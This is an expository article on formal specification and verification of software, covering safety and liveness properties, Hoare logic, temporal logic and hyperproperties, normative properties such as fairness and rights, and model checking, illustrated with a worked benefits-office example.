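# Formal specification and verification of system behaviour and value commitments

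## What do formal specification and formal verification mean?

A formal specification is a statement of how a system should behave, written in a language with an exact grammar and meaning. Formal verification is proving or refuting that the system behaves that way. Engineers have used the two together mostly where a rare failure is very expensive or kills people, such as in processors, operating systems, compilers and the control software of aircraft and metro trains. More recently, researchers have also tried them on systems that learn from data, and on legal and ethical requirements such as fairness and privacy. Mathematical proof gives an unusual degree of certainty, but much of the difficulty of the subject lies in working out exactly what a proof establishes.

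### The basic terms

A *system* is anything whose behaviour someone wants to describe, such as a passenger lift with its motor, doors and buttons. At any moment the system is in some state, which for the lift includes the position of the car and whether the doors are open. A *run* is one complete sequence of states that the system can produce. For example, the car waits at the ground floor, somebody presses a button, the doors close, the car rises to the third floor, and so on through every journey the lift ever makes. A *property* is a condition that each run either meets or fails, such as "the doors never open while the car is between floors". The system has the property only if every possible run meets it. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) similarly defines a correct program as one whose every possible run meets the conditions its makers want.

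The *formal specification* of the lift puts the sentence about the doors into symbols, roughly "in every state, if the doors are open, then the car is level with a floor and its speed is zero". The *implementation* is what runs, here the controller's code, the chip underneath it and the machinery in the shaft. A *model* is a mathematical description of the implementation or its surroundings; a model of the lift might have four floors and two door positions, and leave out the wear on the cable. (People who work on machine learning use "model" for the trained network itself, which is an implementation in the sense used here.) *Verification* means showing that the system, as modelled, meets its specification, for instance by checking every combination of car position and door position that the controller's rules can produce and finding none with the doors open between floors. *Validation* means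 showing that the specification expresses what people meant and need. Someone validating the lift's specification would ask the people who use the building, and would eventually notice that it is incomplete, because a lift whose doors never open would meet it.

The sentence about the doors is a *safety property*, meaning that it rules out a bad event, so a system that does nothing satisfies it. The specification lacks a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens, for example that anyone who presses the button eventually gets to step in. Lamport summarises the distinction as what a program is allowed to do (safety) and what it must eventually do (liveness).

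### Proof and testing

Testing a program means running it on some inputs and checking the outputs. A function of two 64-bit numbers, a standard size on present-day computers, has 2^128 possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to check them all, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Testers therefore choose cases carefully, including typical values, zeros, the largest number and inputs that caused failures before. If the program handles these correctly, they infer that it handles the rest correctly too. That inference is usually right, but it doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on every untested pair.

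A proof can cover all the pairs because it works from something they have in common. Lamport's example is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers (the largest number that divides both). The algorithm keeps two values, x and y. If they are equal, it stops; otherwise it subtracts the smaller from the larger and repeats. Starting from 12 and 16, the run has four states:

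(12, 16) → (12, 4) → (8, 4) → (4, 4)

The answer is 4, and we can prove that the answer is right for any starting pair, not only 12 and 16. Any number that divides both x and y also divides their difference, and any number that divides the difference and the smaller value also divides the larger. So the greatest common divisor of x and y stays the same throughout. Computer scientists call a statement like this an *invariant*, meaning that it holds at the start and every step preserves it. When the algorithm stops, x and y are equal, and the greatest common divisor of a number and itself is that number, so the final value is the greatest common divisor of the starting pair. Proving that the algorithm stops takes a separate argument. Each subtraction lowers the sum of x and y while both stay positive, and a positive whole number cannot keep falling forever.

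A failed proof attempt may produce a *counterexample*, an input or run that violates the specification. Engineers often find this more useful than a successful proof. Wing (2021) describes formal verification as either proving a property once and for all over a large domain or finding a concrete failure that shows the designer what to repair.

Lamport would be happy with a program that did the right thing 99.99% of the times he ran it, and he grants that extensive testing can ensure this for many programs. He bases his case for proof on concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once and the result can depend on which acts first. Two runs with identical inputs can then end differently, and there are so many possible orderings that tests cover only a tiny fraction of them. That fraction may also be unrepresentative. A concurrent program that has worked for years can start to fail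 often because of a slight hardware change, or because other programs are now running on the same machine.

In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) looks back forty years to the paper with which he helped found the field, and adds a reason for proof that he came to late. He had long expected a deadly accident to convert industry to proof, but none did. When a software fault wrecked the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, managers responded with more testing. Hoare thought this reasonable, since a test that exercised the faulty code would have exposed the fault. The threat from hackers did change minds, because attackers look for inputs that no sensible tester would try, so the rarity of a failure in normal use is little reassurance.

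In the same article, Hoare retracts his 1969 prediction that testing would become less and less effective as programs grew, and says his basic mistake was to set proof up in opposition to testing. He explains that tests worked better than he had foreseen because "they test the programmer, not the program", and people who keep failing them either learn to concentrate or leave the profession. He came to see proof and testing as two ways of gathering evidence that support each other. That seems right, partly because a test runs the real implementation, whereas a proof concerns a model of it.

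### A short history

Proofs about programs are almost as old as the stored-program computer. Turing (1949), in *Checking a large routine*, presented one on 24 June 1949 at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, counts it among the three articles that started the subject, along with one by Floyd and one by Hoare. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart and required of every command that if the proposition before it was true, the one after it was too. He credited the underlying ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, extended the method from flowcharts to program text. Both had in mind programs that take an input, compute and stop. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*,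 pointed out that this ignored programs such as operating systems, for which halting is abnormal. He proposed reasoning in temporal logic, which can express requirements over time such as "every request eventually gets an answer". In 1981 Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis independently in France, published the papers that founded model checking. In this method, as their Turing lecture *Model Checking* describes it, an algorithm determines whether an abstract model satisfies a temporal-logic formula and, if it does not, produces a run that shows the source of the problem. Much of the later progress came from speed. In 2009 Hoare crudely estimated that faster computers and better proof algorithms had together brought a trillion-fold improvement since 1969.

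### From intention to the world

A proof of correctness sits in the middle of a chain with four members:

value or intention → formula → model → physical system

In formal specification and verification, a formula is meant to capture what somebody wants, a proof shows that a model satisfies the formula, and the model is meant to describe a physical system. Hoare's 1969 paper already outlines this chain. He wrote that if the user's intentions can be described rigorously, a programmer can prove that the program fulfils them. With further proofs for the compiler and the hardware, people could then rely on the results with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics.

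Proof covers only the link between formula and model. This link can be proved because both are mathematical objects. Wing gives the usual notation, E, M ⊨ P, which means that in environment E, the model M satisfies the property P. The notation includes E because no program works in every environment. Lamport remarks that Euclid's algorithm gives wrong answers if the operating system can change x and y at any time, so the proof has to include the assumption that it does not.

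The link between intention and formula needs judgement, and a small program in Hoare's 1969 paper shows how it can go wrong while the proof stays sound. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0, and as long as y is no larger than r it takes y away from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves, for all non-negative whole numbers, that at the end r is smaller than y and

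x = r + y × q

which looks like everything one could ask of a division. Now let y be 0. Taking away 0 leaves r as it was, so the program goes round for ever and never produces an answer. The theorem is still true, since it only concerns what holds *if* the program stops. Hoare knew this perfectly well and called his formula a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. Somebody who heard only that the program had a proof of correctness, however, would expect it to finish.

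Only a proof of a different formula would have helped such a person, and to ask for one they would first have had to notice that the old formula fell short. Checking whether a formula matches the intention is called validation. People can read the specification critically, derive consequences from it and see whether these surprise them, or try it on cases where they already know what they want. All of that can raise confidence in the formula, but none of it proves that the formula matches the intention, because the intention was never a mathematical object. In 1969 Hoare covered this problem with a single "if". Forty years later he wrote that verification "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself", and added that at some point an engineer will judge a more detailed specification to cost more than it is worth.

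Showing that a model matches the physical system takes evidence. Hoare's early paper illustrates why. In ordinary arithmetic, x + 1 is always greater than x, but a computer has a largest number, and its designers must decide what happens beyond it. Hoare imagines a tiny machine that can represent only 0, 1, 2 and 3. Depending on the design, 3 + 1 may have no result, stay at 3, or wrap round to 0. A proof that relied on x + 1 being greater than x could be mathematically flawless and still fail to describe any of the three designs. Hoare's remedy was to write the machine's actual behaviour into the axioms. That is sound advice, but somebody must then check that the physical machine behaves as the axioms require. Further proofs about the circuits would still leave the question of whether the electronics physically behave as assumed. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof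 to mean what it appears to mean: the program that checks the proof, the model of the hardware, and the stated assumptions.

### Normative properties and rights

In the lift example, a mismatch between intention and formula is fairly easy to fix. If two engineers disagree about what counts as "between floors", the building's owner can decide. The sentence about the doors is a technical property, which describes behaviour that somebody is entitled to choose. A *normative property* concerns what ought to be, such as lawful, fair or rights-respecting conduct, and the people who build the system do not set the standard. A bank can write a formula for fair lending and prove that its software satisfies it, but a court may still find the lending unfair.

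A property can also be hard to specify even when it can be defined exactly. Wing notes that fairness has many reasonable formal definitions, some of which are incompatible with each other. Suppose an employer receives applications from two groups of 100 people, with 60 qualified candidates in one group and 30 in the other, and hires exactly the qualified ones. The employer satisfies *equal odds*, which requires the same error rates in both groups, because it makes no mistakes in either. It fails *demographic parity*, which requires the same selection rate, because it hires 60% of one group and 30% of the other. A verifier could work with either definition, but someone must first choose between them on moral and legal grounds. Wing writes that transparency and ethics, by contrast, "have yet to be formalized or may not be formalizable". She suggests that legal, policy and social rules might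 provide a context in which a narrower question can be stated formally.

Rights are normative properties that the law has already put into words, which gives the specifier a starting point. The form of the formula depends partly on the kind of right. A *negative right* is a right not to be interfered with, such as the right not to have one's letters opened. It resembles a safety property because it forbids an event, and a single opened letter is enough to show a breach. Other rights are rights to be given something, such as schooling or a lawyer. These require action and resources, so a system that does nothing violates them.

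Rights also differ in whether they allow exceptions. The right not to be tortured is absolute, so torture is never lawful. A *qualified right* may lawfully be limited under stated conditions. The privacy of letters is a qualified right in most legal systems, since the police may open letters for certain purposes and with proper authority. "Never open a letter" is therefore the wrong formula. "Never open a letter unless there is a warrant on file" is closer to the law, and one could verify a mail-handling system against it. But the law usually also requires the interference to be necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and "necessary" and "proportionate" are themselves normative words. A system built to this formula would wait for a judge's decision, but people would still have to decide whether the judge should have granted the warrant. Anyone trying to specify respect for human rights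 as a whole would face this kind of question many times.

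## How is intended behaviour written as a formula?

"Never open a letter unless there is a warrant on file" is still an English sentence, and a verifier needs a formula. The kind of formula depends on the requirement, and one invented example can show the main kinds. A benefits office pays people a monthly benefit, and a computer program handles the cases. The program pays the benefit, makes deductions to recover earlier overpayments, sends letters, and can suspend a payment. A run is the day-by-day history of one case from the opening of the file.

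### The deduction rule

The program computes each month's deduction r from the monthly benefit b and the claimant's debt d, all in whole euros. The office must never take more than the claimant owes, or more than a fifth of the benefit. Only the values before and after the calculation matter here, so a notation that goes back to Hoare is enough. In its modern form one writes {P} S {Q}, where S is a piece of program, P is the *precondition* and Q is the *postcondition*. The triple means, as *Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics* (2026) defines it, that if S starts in a state satisfying P and terminates, it ends in a state satisfying Q. A first attempt at the rule, with ∧ for "and", is

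{b ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ 0} Deduct {0 ≤ r ∧ r ≤ d ∧ 5r ≤ b}

This looks right, but the letters in the postcondition stand for values at the end. A program could overwrite the debt with 1,000 and the benefit with 5,000, deduct 1,000 from somebody who owed 20, and satisfy the formula. The usual cure is to add variables that the program never touches and that record the initial values:

{b = b₀ ∧ d = d₀ ∧ b₀ ≥ 0 ∧ d₀ ≥ 0} Deduct {0 ≤ r ∧ r ≤ d₀ ∧ 5r ≤ b₀}

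The formula means that if the benefit and the debt are not negative at the start, and the calculation finishes, then the deduction is not negative and is no larger than either the original debt or a fifth of the original benefit.

For a claimant with a benefit of 800 and a debt of 300, any deduction from 0 to 160 satisfies the specification. Hoare anticipated this looseness in 1969, writing that assertions usually give general relationships between values rather than fixing each value. An office that wanted to recover debts quickly could require the deduction r to equal the smaller of d₀ and a fifth of b₀, rounded down, which would allow only 160 here. The looser version lets the office introduce gentler repayment plans later without changing the specification.

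The triple also puts no condition on the result when the precondition is false, as it is if the file shows a debt of −50 because the office owes the claimant money. Somebody has to make sure that the rest of the program never passes such a number to Deduct.

### The notice rule

The office may suspend a payment only if it gave notice at least 14 days ago. This rule concerns the whole course of a case, which is what Pnueli's temporal logic is for. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, sets out the standard version, linear-time temporal logic. Its formulas are true or false at a position in a run, here a day, and it has these main operators:

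- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next position.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later position.

The last two are abbreviations. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for "not F not φ".

All of these look forward, whereas the notice lies in the past. One way round this is to let the model carry the necessary dates. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, mentions that one can represent time by an ordinary variable and add a process that does nothing but increase it. Let t be today's date, counted in days, and let n be the day on which the office gave notice of the present suspension, with n infinite if it gave none. With → for "if … then", the rule is

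G (suspended → n + 14 ≤ t)

The formula means that on every day of the case, if the payment is suspended, then the office gave notice of that suspension at least 14 days earlier. The variable n can be what *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) calls an auxiliary or ghost variable, one that records information about the execution without influencing it. Its exact definition matters, because if n were the date of the office's last letter, a six-year-old letter about something else would permit a suspension today.

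This is a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run that satisfies it. Suppose the office gives notice on day 100 and suspends the payment on day 110. The run has then broken the rule, and nothing the office does later can change that, even restoring the payment on day 111 with interest and an apology.

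### The reply rule

Notice is of little use if nobody reads the answers. For each reply i that a claimant sends, the office requires

G (received(i) → F read(i))

The formula means that whenever reply i arrives, a person reads it then or later. Without the i, a clerk could let fifty replies pile up, read one, and satisfy the formula for all fifty.

The office could make the weaker promise that a person *can* read every reply. *Proving Possibility Properties* (2016) uses the example of a keyboard to question the value of such a promise. Knowing that a q *might* appear on the screen after someone types it is not very useful. A user wants to know that no q appears unless someone typed it, which is a safety property, and that a typed q eventually appears.

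The reply rule is a liveness property. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, this means that every finite beginning of a run can be extended to a run that has the property. So nobody can show that the office has broken the rule from what has happened so far. A claimant whose letter has gone unread for nine years cannot show a breach, because a clerk may still read it tomorrow.

This sounds like a good reason to prefer a deadline, and for a real office I think it would be. Let a(i) be the day on which reply i arrived, and let "unread" mean that it has arrived and nobody has read it. Then

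G (unread(i) → t ≤ a(i) + 30)

requires a person to read it within 30 days. This is a safety property, since the breach shows on the thirty-first day. Lamport makes the same point about a program that must finish within a billion years. He still defends plain liveness as a useful compromise, because modelling time is usually not worth the effort and an algorithm that never terminates won't terminate in a billion years either. If the benefits program sends some replies to a folder that no clerk ever opens, a verifier can discover this from the plain reply rule, without a model of the clerks' working hours.

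### Splitting a property into safety and liveness

Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness. Suppose the office promises to go on paying until a person has decided the case, and promises that a person will decide it:

paying U decided

An office that commits to keep paying until it makes a decision can break that commitment by stopping payment early, which can be detected the day it happens. It can also pay forever without deciding, which can never be detected because a decision could still come later. The formula therefore combines a safety property (payment never stops before a decision) with a liveness property (a decision eventually comes).

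Alpern and Schneider treat a property of single runs as the set of runs that have it, and they proved that every such set is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, but the argument also works in plain words.

For any property P, let S be the set of runs whose every finite beginning can be continued to a run in P. A run is outside S only if one of its beginnings cannot be continued this way. Every run with that beginning is then also outside S, so S is a safety property. S contains all of P. Let L consist of the runs in P and all the runs outside S. A run in both S and L must be in P, so the intersection of S and L is exactly P.

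It remains to show that L is a liveness property, which means that every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning can be continued to a run in P, that run is in L. If it cannot, all its continuations are outside S, and L contains everything outside S.

The theorem is useful because the two parts call for different kinds of proof. One proves safety with an invariant, and liveness by finding a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. The proof about Euclid's algorithm needed both. The deduction rule covers only calculations that finish, so it is purely a safety property and needs only an invariant. If the office also wants every calculation to finish, it has to add that as a liveness property and prove it separately. Without this link to methods of proof, the theorem would mean less, since Alpern and Schneider also show that every property is the intersection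 of two *liveness* properties, provided the system has at least two possible states.

### The equal-treatment rule

Two claimants who differ only in nationality must get the same decision. Write D(g, u) for the program's decision about a claimant of nationality g, where u is everything else in the file. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, express this kind of requirement as

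D(g₁, u) = D(g₂, u) for all g₁, g₂ and u

In words: changing the nationality and nothing else never changes the decision. To say the same about a case that unfolds over time, one needs a temporal logic that can mention two runs at once. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced one called HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" (∀π) and "for some run" (∃π) to the operators above. Let u(π) be everything the program reads about the case in run π apart from nationality, treated as fixed when the case opens. With ↔ for "if and only if", the equal-treatment rule is

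∀π ∀π′ ( u(π) = u(π′) → G (suspended(π) ↔ suspended(π′)) )

The formula means that if the program reads the same things in any two possible cases, whether or not nationality matches, then on every day the payment is suspended in both cases or in neither. The formula doesn't mention nationality, and it rules out any influence of nationality by leaving it off the list of things that have to match.

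The formula also rules out random choices. If the program randomly suspends one case in a hundred pending an inspection, two identical files can get different results, even though nationality plays no part. Teuber and Beckert handle random choices by treating the random draw as another input. If u includes the draw, only cases with the same file and the same draw must get the same result.

No property of single runs can express equal treatment. Suppose some property P did. An office that suspends everyone with a certain file, whatever their nationality, treats people equally, so all its runs have P. A second office handles every other file the same way but never suspends anyone with that file. It also treats people equally, so all its runs have P too. A third office suspends Canadians with that file, pays everyone else who has it, and handles all other files as the first two do. Each of its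 runs also occurs in one of the first two offices, so each has P. The third office would then count as treating people equally, even though it treats Canadians with that file worse than others with the same file.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such requirements their name. A *hyperproperty* is a condition on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. The paper also extended the distinction between safety and liveness to hyperproperties. For the equal-treatment rule, the bad event is a pair of runs, so an auditor cannot find a breach in a single complete case file and needs either two files or the program itself.

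The same formula can express secrecy. Suppose the office pays rent directly to landlords, and a landlord must not learn a tenant's medical diagnosis. The diagnosis replaces nationality in the formula, and what the landlord sees replaces the suspension. What the landlord sees can include when a letter arrives as well as what it says. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero. Its output reveals nothing, but it runs longer for larger numbers, so anyone who times it learns something about the number. Similarly, if certain diagnoses trigger an extra check that delays the landlord's letter by three days, a formula that compares only the wording of the letters will miss the leak.

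The equal-treatment formula is also limited, because u may contain traces of nationality. A program that suspends everyone with a foreign bank account can satisfy the formula even if most of the people it suspends are foreigners. Teuber and Beckert say that without further assumptions their method covers only unequal treatment. To go further, they add a causal model of how the attributes depend on each other.

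The set of cases the formula covers also matters. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) warns that a system can be fair in this sense for each of two attributes separately but not for the pair. That cannot happen with D as defined here, because every combination of attributes is a possible input, and the decision stays the same when the nationality is changed and again when the sex is changed. It can happen when the formula covers only the files in some data set, and that data set has no file in which only one of the two attributes is changed.

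### The error bound

The office accepts that it will sometimes suspend a payment wrongly, and wants this to be rare. With Pr for probability,

Pr ( F (suspended ∧ entitled) ) ≤ 0.001

The formula means that, for a case drawn at random, the probability that the payment is suspended on at least one day when the claimant is entitled to it is at most one in a thousand.

The error bound is also a property of the whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a computer service's response time. A requirement that the mean response time in each run be below one second can be checked one run at a time, but a requirement that the mean over all runs be below one second can't, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Similarly, no single wrongful suspension breaks the error bound, so the program may still meet its specification even if its mistake causes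 a claimant to lose a month's rent.

The choice of denominator makes a large difference. With 200,000 cases, the bound allows about 200 wrongful suspensions, so if the office suspends only 400 payments, half of them may be wrongful. To limit the share of suspensions that are wrongful, the office would put a bound on Pr(entitled | suspended), the probability that a claimant whose payment has been suspended was entitled to it. A bound of 0.01 would allow about 4 wrongful suspensions among the 400. Neither bound controls who bears the errors, which could all fall on people from one town.

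Whether the formula holds also depends on facts outside the program. The probabilities depend partly on the mix of people who apply, so if a large factory closes and thousands of unusual cases arrive, the error rate can rise above the bound even though the program hasn't changed. "Entitled" also refers to a person's status under the law, which the program can't simply look up in the file, so it can suspend people wrongly.

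### What the rules leave open

These formulas don't specify the programming language, the order in which clerks read replies, or whether the office waits 14 days or 40. The office leaves these open so that the people who build and run the system can choose. If every permitted run has a property of single runs, their choices cannot break it, because they only rule out some of those runs.

A system that satisfies a hyperproperty can stop satisfying it when some of its runs are removed. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its *possible* outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it meets the requirement that they not depend on the secret. A programmer then makes the system always output the secret bit. Every run of the new system was a run of the old one, but the output now reveals the secret. The equal-treatment rule does not have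 this problem, because it requires all pairs of runs to match, and removing runs cannot create a pair that doesn't.

A specification can also leave things open by accident. For example, a program might never pay anyone, make a deduction, send a letter or accept mail. A deduction of zero satisfies the deduction rule. If "suspended" means that the office has stopped a payment it had begun, nothing is ever suspended, so the program satisfies the notice rule and makes no wrongful suspensions. It treats all nationalities alike, and it satisfies the reply rule because no reply ever counts as received. Lamport makes the same point about mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in a critical section of their code at once. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies that rule trivially.

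The specification must also state what the office is for. The formula G (due → F paid) requires that whenever a payment falls due, the claimant eventually gets it, which excludes the program that pays nobody. A program that pays everyone forever, including the dead, still satisfies every requirement so far. The office could exclude it by adding G (deathReported → F suspended).

Adding such requirements can leave a program unable to satisfy all its rules, even though it has not yet broken any. Suppose that the office, out of consideration for the family, also forbids the program to send letters once someone has reported a death, and that letters are its only way of giving notice. After a daughter phones to report that her father has died, the program can no longer give notice, but it must eventually suspend and may not do so without notice. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*,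 calls a safety property and a liveness property *machine closed* if every finite beginning that satisfies the first can be continued so as to satisfy both. The office's rules are not machine closed, because recording the daughter's call breaks no rule but makes it impossible to satisfy them all. Lamport advises against writing system specifications like this, because one can no longer tell whether a step is allowed by looking at the rule for single steps.

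## How is an implementation proved to meet its specification?

Once the office has its formulas, somebody has to show that the program satisfies them. The best way depends on the program. Hoare's logic suits a short calculation, because the proof follows the program's text line by line. The notice rule is about the order of events, so it is easier to have a computer go through every state the program can reach. For large systems, people often write a proof that another program can check.

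### Proving a repayment loop correct

A claimant owes 250 euros and gets a benefit of 1,000 a month. The deduction rule would let the office take a fifth of the benefit, but the office has agreed to take no more than 10%, which is 100 a month. Let d be the remaining debt, p the total repaid so far and r the latest deduction. The program is

```
d := 250;  p := 0;  r := 0;
while d > 0 do
    r := min(d, 100);
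    d := d − r;
    p := p + r
```

The sign := gives the variable on its left the value on its right, and min(d, 100) is the smaller of the two numbers. The loop runs three times:

| Month | r | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 250 |

For one debt, this table is all the evidence anyone needs. A proof is worth the trouble because the same argument works for other debts and benefits. It starts from an invariant:

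d + p = 250 ∧ d ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ r ≤ 100

This holds before the loop starts, since 250 + 0 = 250 and r is 0. The main work is to show that each pass through the loop preserves it, and for this Hoare supplies a rule about assignments that runs backwards. For a statement to be true after x := f, the same statement with f in place of x must be true before it, because x afterwards has the value that f had before. Applying the rule to the three lines of the loop, from the bottom up, gives the condition that must hold before each line:

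- before p := p + r: d + (p + r) = 250 ∧ d ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ r ≤ 100
- before d := d − r: (d − r) + (p + r) = 250 ∧ d − r ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ r ≤ 100
- before r := min(d, 100): d + p = 250 ∧ d − min(d, 100) ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ min(d, 100) ≤ 100

In the last condition, the two copies of min(d, 100) in the sum have cancelled. At the start of a pass, the invariant holds and d is positive. So min(d, 100) is not negative, and it is at most d and at most 100. The last condition is therefore true, and the invariant holds again at the end of the pass.

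Hoare's rule for loops turns this into a statement about the whole loop. If S preserves the invariant I whenever the loop condition B is true, then

{I} while B do S {I ∧ ¬B}

where ¬ means "not". When this loop ends, d ≥ 0 holds and d > 0 does not, so d is 0 and p is 250. The office has collected exactly what the claimant owed. The invariant also holds after every pass, so no deduction along the way exceeded 100.

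All of this assumes that the loop ends, which needs a separate proof, as it did for Euclid's algorithm. The program counts in whole euros. While the debt is positive, each pass lowers it by at least 1, and it never goes below 0, so there are at most 250 passes. This proof depends on counting in whole euros, because if the plan took 10% of the *remaining debt* and allowed fractions of a cent, the debt would go from 250 to 225, 202.50, 182.25 and so on, always falling and never reaching 0.

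The general version replaces 250 with any debt and 100 with a tenth of the benefit, rounded down. The invariant works as before, but the proof that the loop ends now only holds if the benefit is at least 10 euros. With a benefit of 9 euros, the monthly limit would be 0, so the program would deduct nothing each month and the loop would never end.

A failed proof can also reveal an error in the program. If the programmer had written r := 100, the proof would require d − 100 ≥ 0 at the start of each pass, which does not follow from d > 0. This inequality is false in the third month, when d = 50 and the office would take 50 euros too much.

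A statement can also be true at every point in a program and still be too weak to serve as an invariant. In the correct program, p never exceeds 250. But if p ≤ 250 is the whole invariant, the proof has to cover a pass that starts with p = 250 and d = 100, and that pass raises p to 350. The program never reaches that starting state, but p ≤ 250 alone does not exclude it. The proof needs a stronger invariant, here that d and p add up to 250. Finding a strong enough invariant is often the hardest part of a proof.

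Hoare's proof for his division program takes twelve numbered lines, and he called it "excessively tedious". In *Model Checking*, Emerson recalls that a very short program might need a paper of several pages, and that proofs for industrial programs were too hard to construct. Today, a programmer can write down the invariant and leave much of the rest to a tool. The tool works out conditions like the ones above and passes them to an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are those of arithmetic, arrays and so on.) To check the faulty program, the solver looks for a d with d > 0 and d − 100 < 0, and may return 50. For the correct program, it finds that no values break the conditions, which proves them.

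Hoare's 1969 rules did not cover arrays, subroutines or parallel execution, and he expected real difficulty with pointers, variables that hold the location of other data. Apt and Olderog's history of the method covers separation logic, which deals with pointers, and relational Hoare logic, which compares two executions. A proof of the equal-treatment rule must make this kind of comparison.

### Searching for a breach of the notice rule

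The notice rule allows a suspension only if the office gave notice at least 14 days earlier. This example shortens the period to 2 days so that the search fits on a page. In the draft program, a clerk who wants to suspend a payment queues a letter for the post room. The program then starts counting days and suspends the payment when the count reaches 2. But the letter counts as notice only once the post room has sent it.

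A model of this needs two numbers: q, the days since the clerk queued the letter, and s, the days since the post room sent it. Both stop at 2, which then means "2 or more", and a dash means that the event hasn't happened. Each day, the following happens in order:

1. Any count that has started goes up by 1.
2. If there is no letter yet, the clerk may queue one, which sets q to 0.
3. If a letter is waiting, the post room may send it, which sets s to 0.
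4. The draft program suspends the payment if q is 2.

The word "may" means the model includes both possibilities, so nobody has to predict how fast the post room works. In this model, the notice rule is that the payment is suspended only when s is 2.

A model checker begins with the state in which there is no letter, finds every state that can follow it, then every state that can follow those, and continues until nothing new turns up. Here it finds ten states, written as (q, s):

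| Earliest day | States |
|---|---|
| 0 | (–, –) |
| 1 | (0, –), (0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, –), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| 3 | (2, –), (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2) |

The draft program suspends the payment in all four states in the bottom row, and three of them break the rule. A checker that remembers how it reached each state can print the whole run. For (2, –) it is:

- Monday: the clerk queues the letter, and the post room doesn't get to it.
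- Tuesday: the letter is still in the queue.
- Wednesday: the letter is still in the queue, the count reaches 2, and the program suspends the payment.

The claimant loses the money without any notice. In the run to (2, 1), the letter goes out on Tuesday and the claimant has one day's notice. If the post room sends each letter on the day it arrives, the program only passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (2, 2), and works correctly. An office with a prompt post room could therefore test the draft for months and not see the fault until a strike delayed the letters.

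The repaired program suspends the payment when s is 2 instead of when q is 2. The letters move as before, so the search finds the same ten combinations, but the program now suspends the payment only in (2, 2). The search covers every state the model can reach and finds no breach, which proves that the repaired model satisfies the rule.

This does not prove the rule for 14 days, since a program can be right for one period and wrong for another. But the 14-day model has only 136 reachable states, so a computer can search it directly. The example uses a shorter period only because it is easier to print.

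Liveness properties need a different search, because no finite beginning of a run can violate them. Suppose the office also wants every queued letter to go out eventually. In the repaired model, a run can reach (2, –) and stay there forever, with the letter still waiting. A model checker finds this by looking for a loop in which the letter never goes out. The office can add a *fairness* assumption, for example that the post room does not neglect a waiting letter forever. The property then holds, provided the real post room behaves as assumed.

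Clarke writes in *Model Checking* that one cannot overestimate the importance of counterexamples, and that some people use model checking only to get them. His first checker did not produce them, but Michael Browne added them to a later checker in 1984. Emerson argues that counterexamples helped model checking spread because most programs are wrong, so engineers need to find faults more often than they need to certify that there are none.

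### When there are too many states

The time such a search takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. A system with n parts that each have m states may have mⁿ states in total, and this rapid growth is called *state explosion*. If twenty cases share a post room that can send only a few letters a day, a delay in one case can delay another, so the checker can no longer treat each case separately. Twenty cases with ten states each have up to 10^20 combinations, which would take more than 3,000 years to list at a billion a second. Emerson estimates that simply listing the states is adequate for systems with about a million states.

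In *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) dealt with such numbers by storing sets of states as formulas. For instance, the formula "s is 2 in case 1" stands for 10^19 of the 10^20 combinations, and it stays the same length when the office adds another twenty cases. The checker starts with a formula for the initial state. It then computes a formula for the states reachable in one more step, combines the two formulas, and repeats until the set stops growing. For the single case above, the successive sets have 1, 3, 6, 10 and 10 states.

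Burch and colleagues stored the formulas as *binary decision diagrams*. These are graphs of yes-or-no questions about the bits of a state, asked in a fixed order, with identical parts merged. For a given order, each set has exactly one diagram, so it is easy to check whether the last step added anything. According to Clarke, Kenneth McMillan had the idea of using the diagrams this way in 1987, as a graduate student, and later refinements raised the number of states the method could handle beyond 10^120. The method relies on regularity in the system, and Burch and colleagues say that it does not prevent an explosion in every case. Multiplication is a well-known example, because the diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers grows exponentially with n, whatever the order of the questions.

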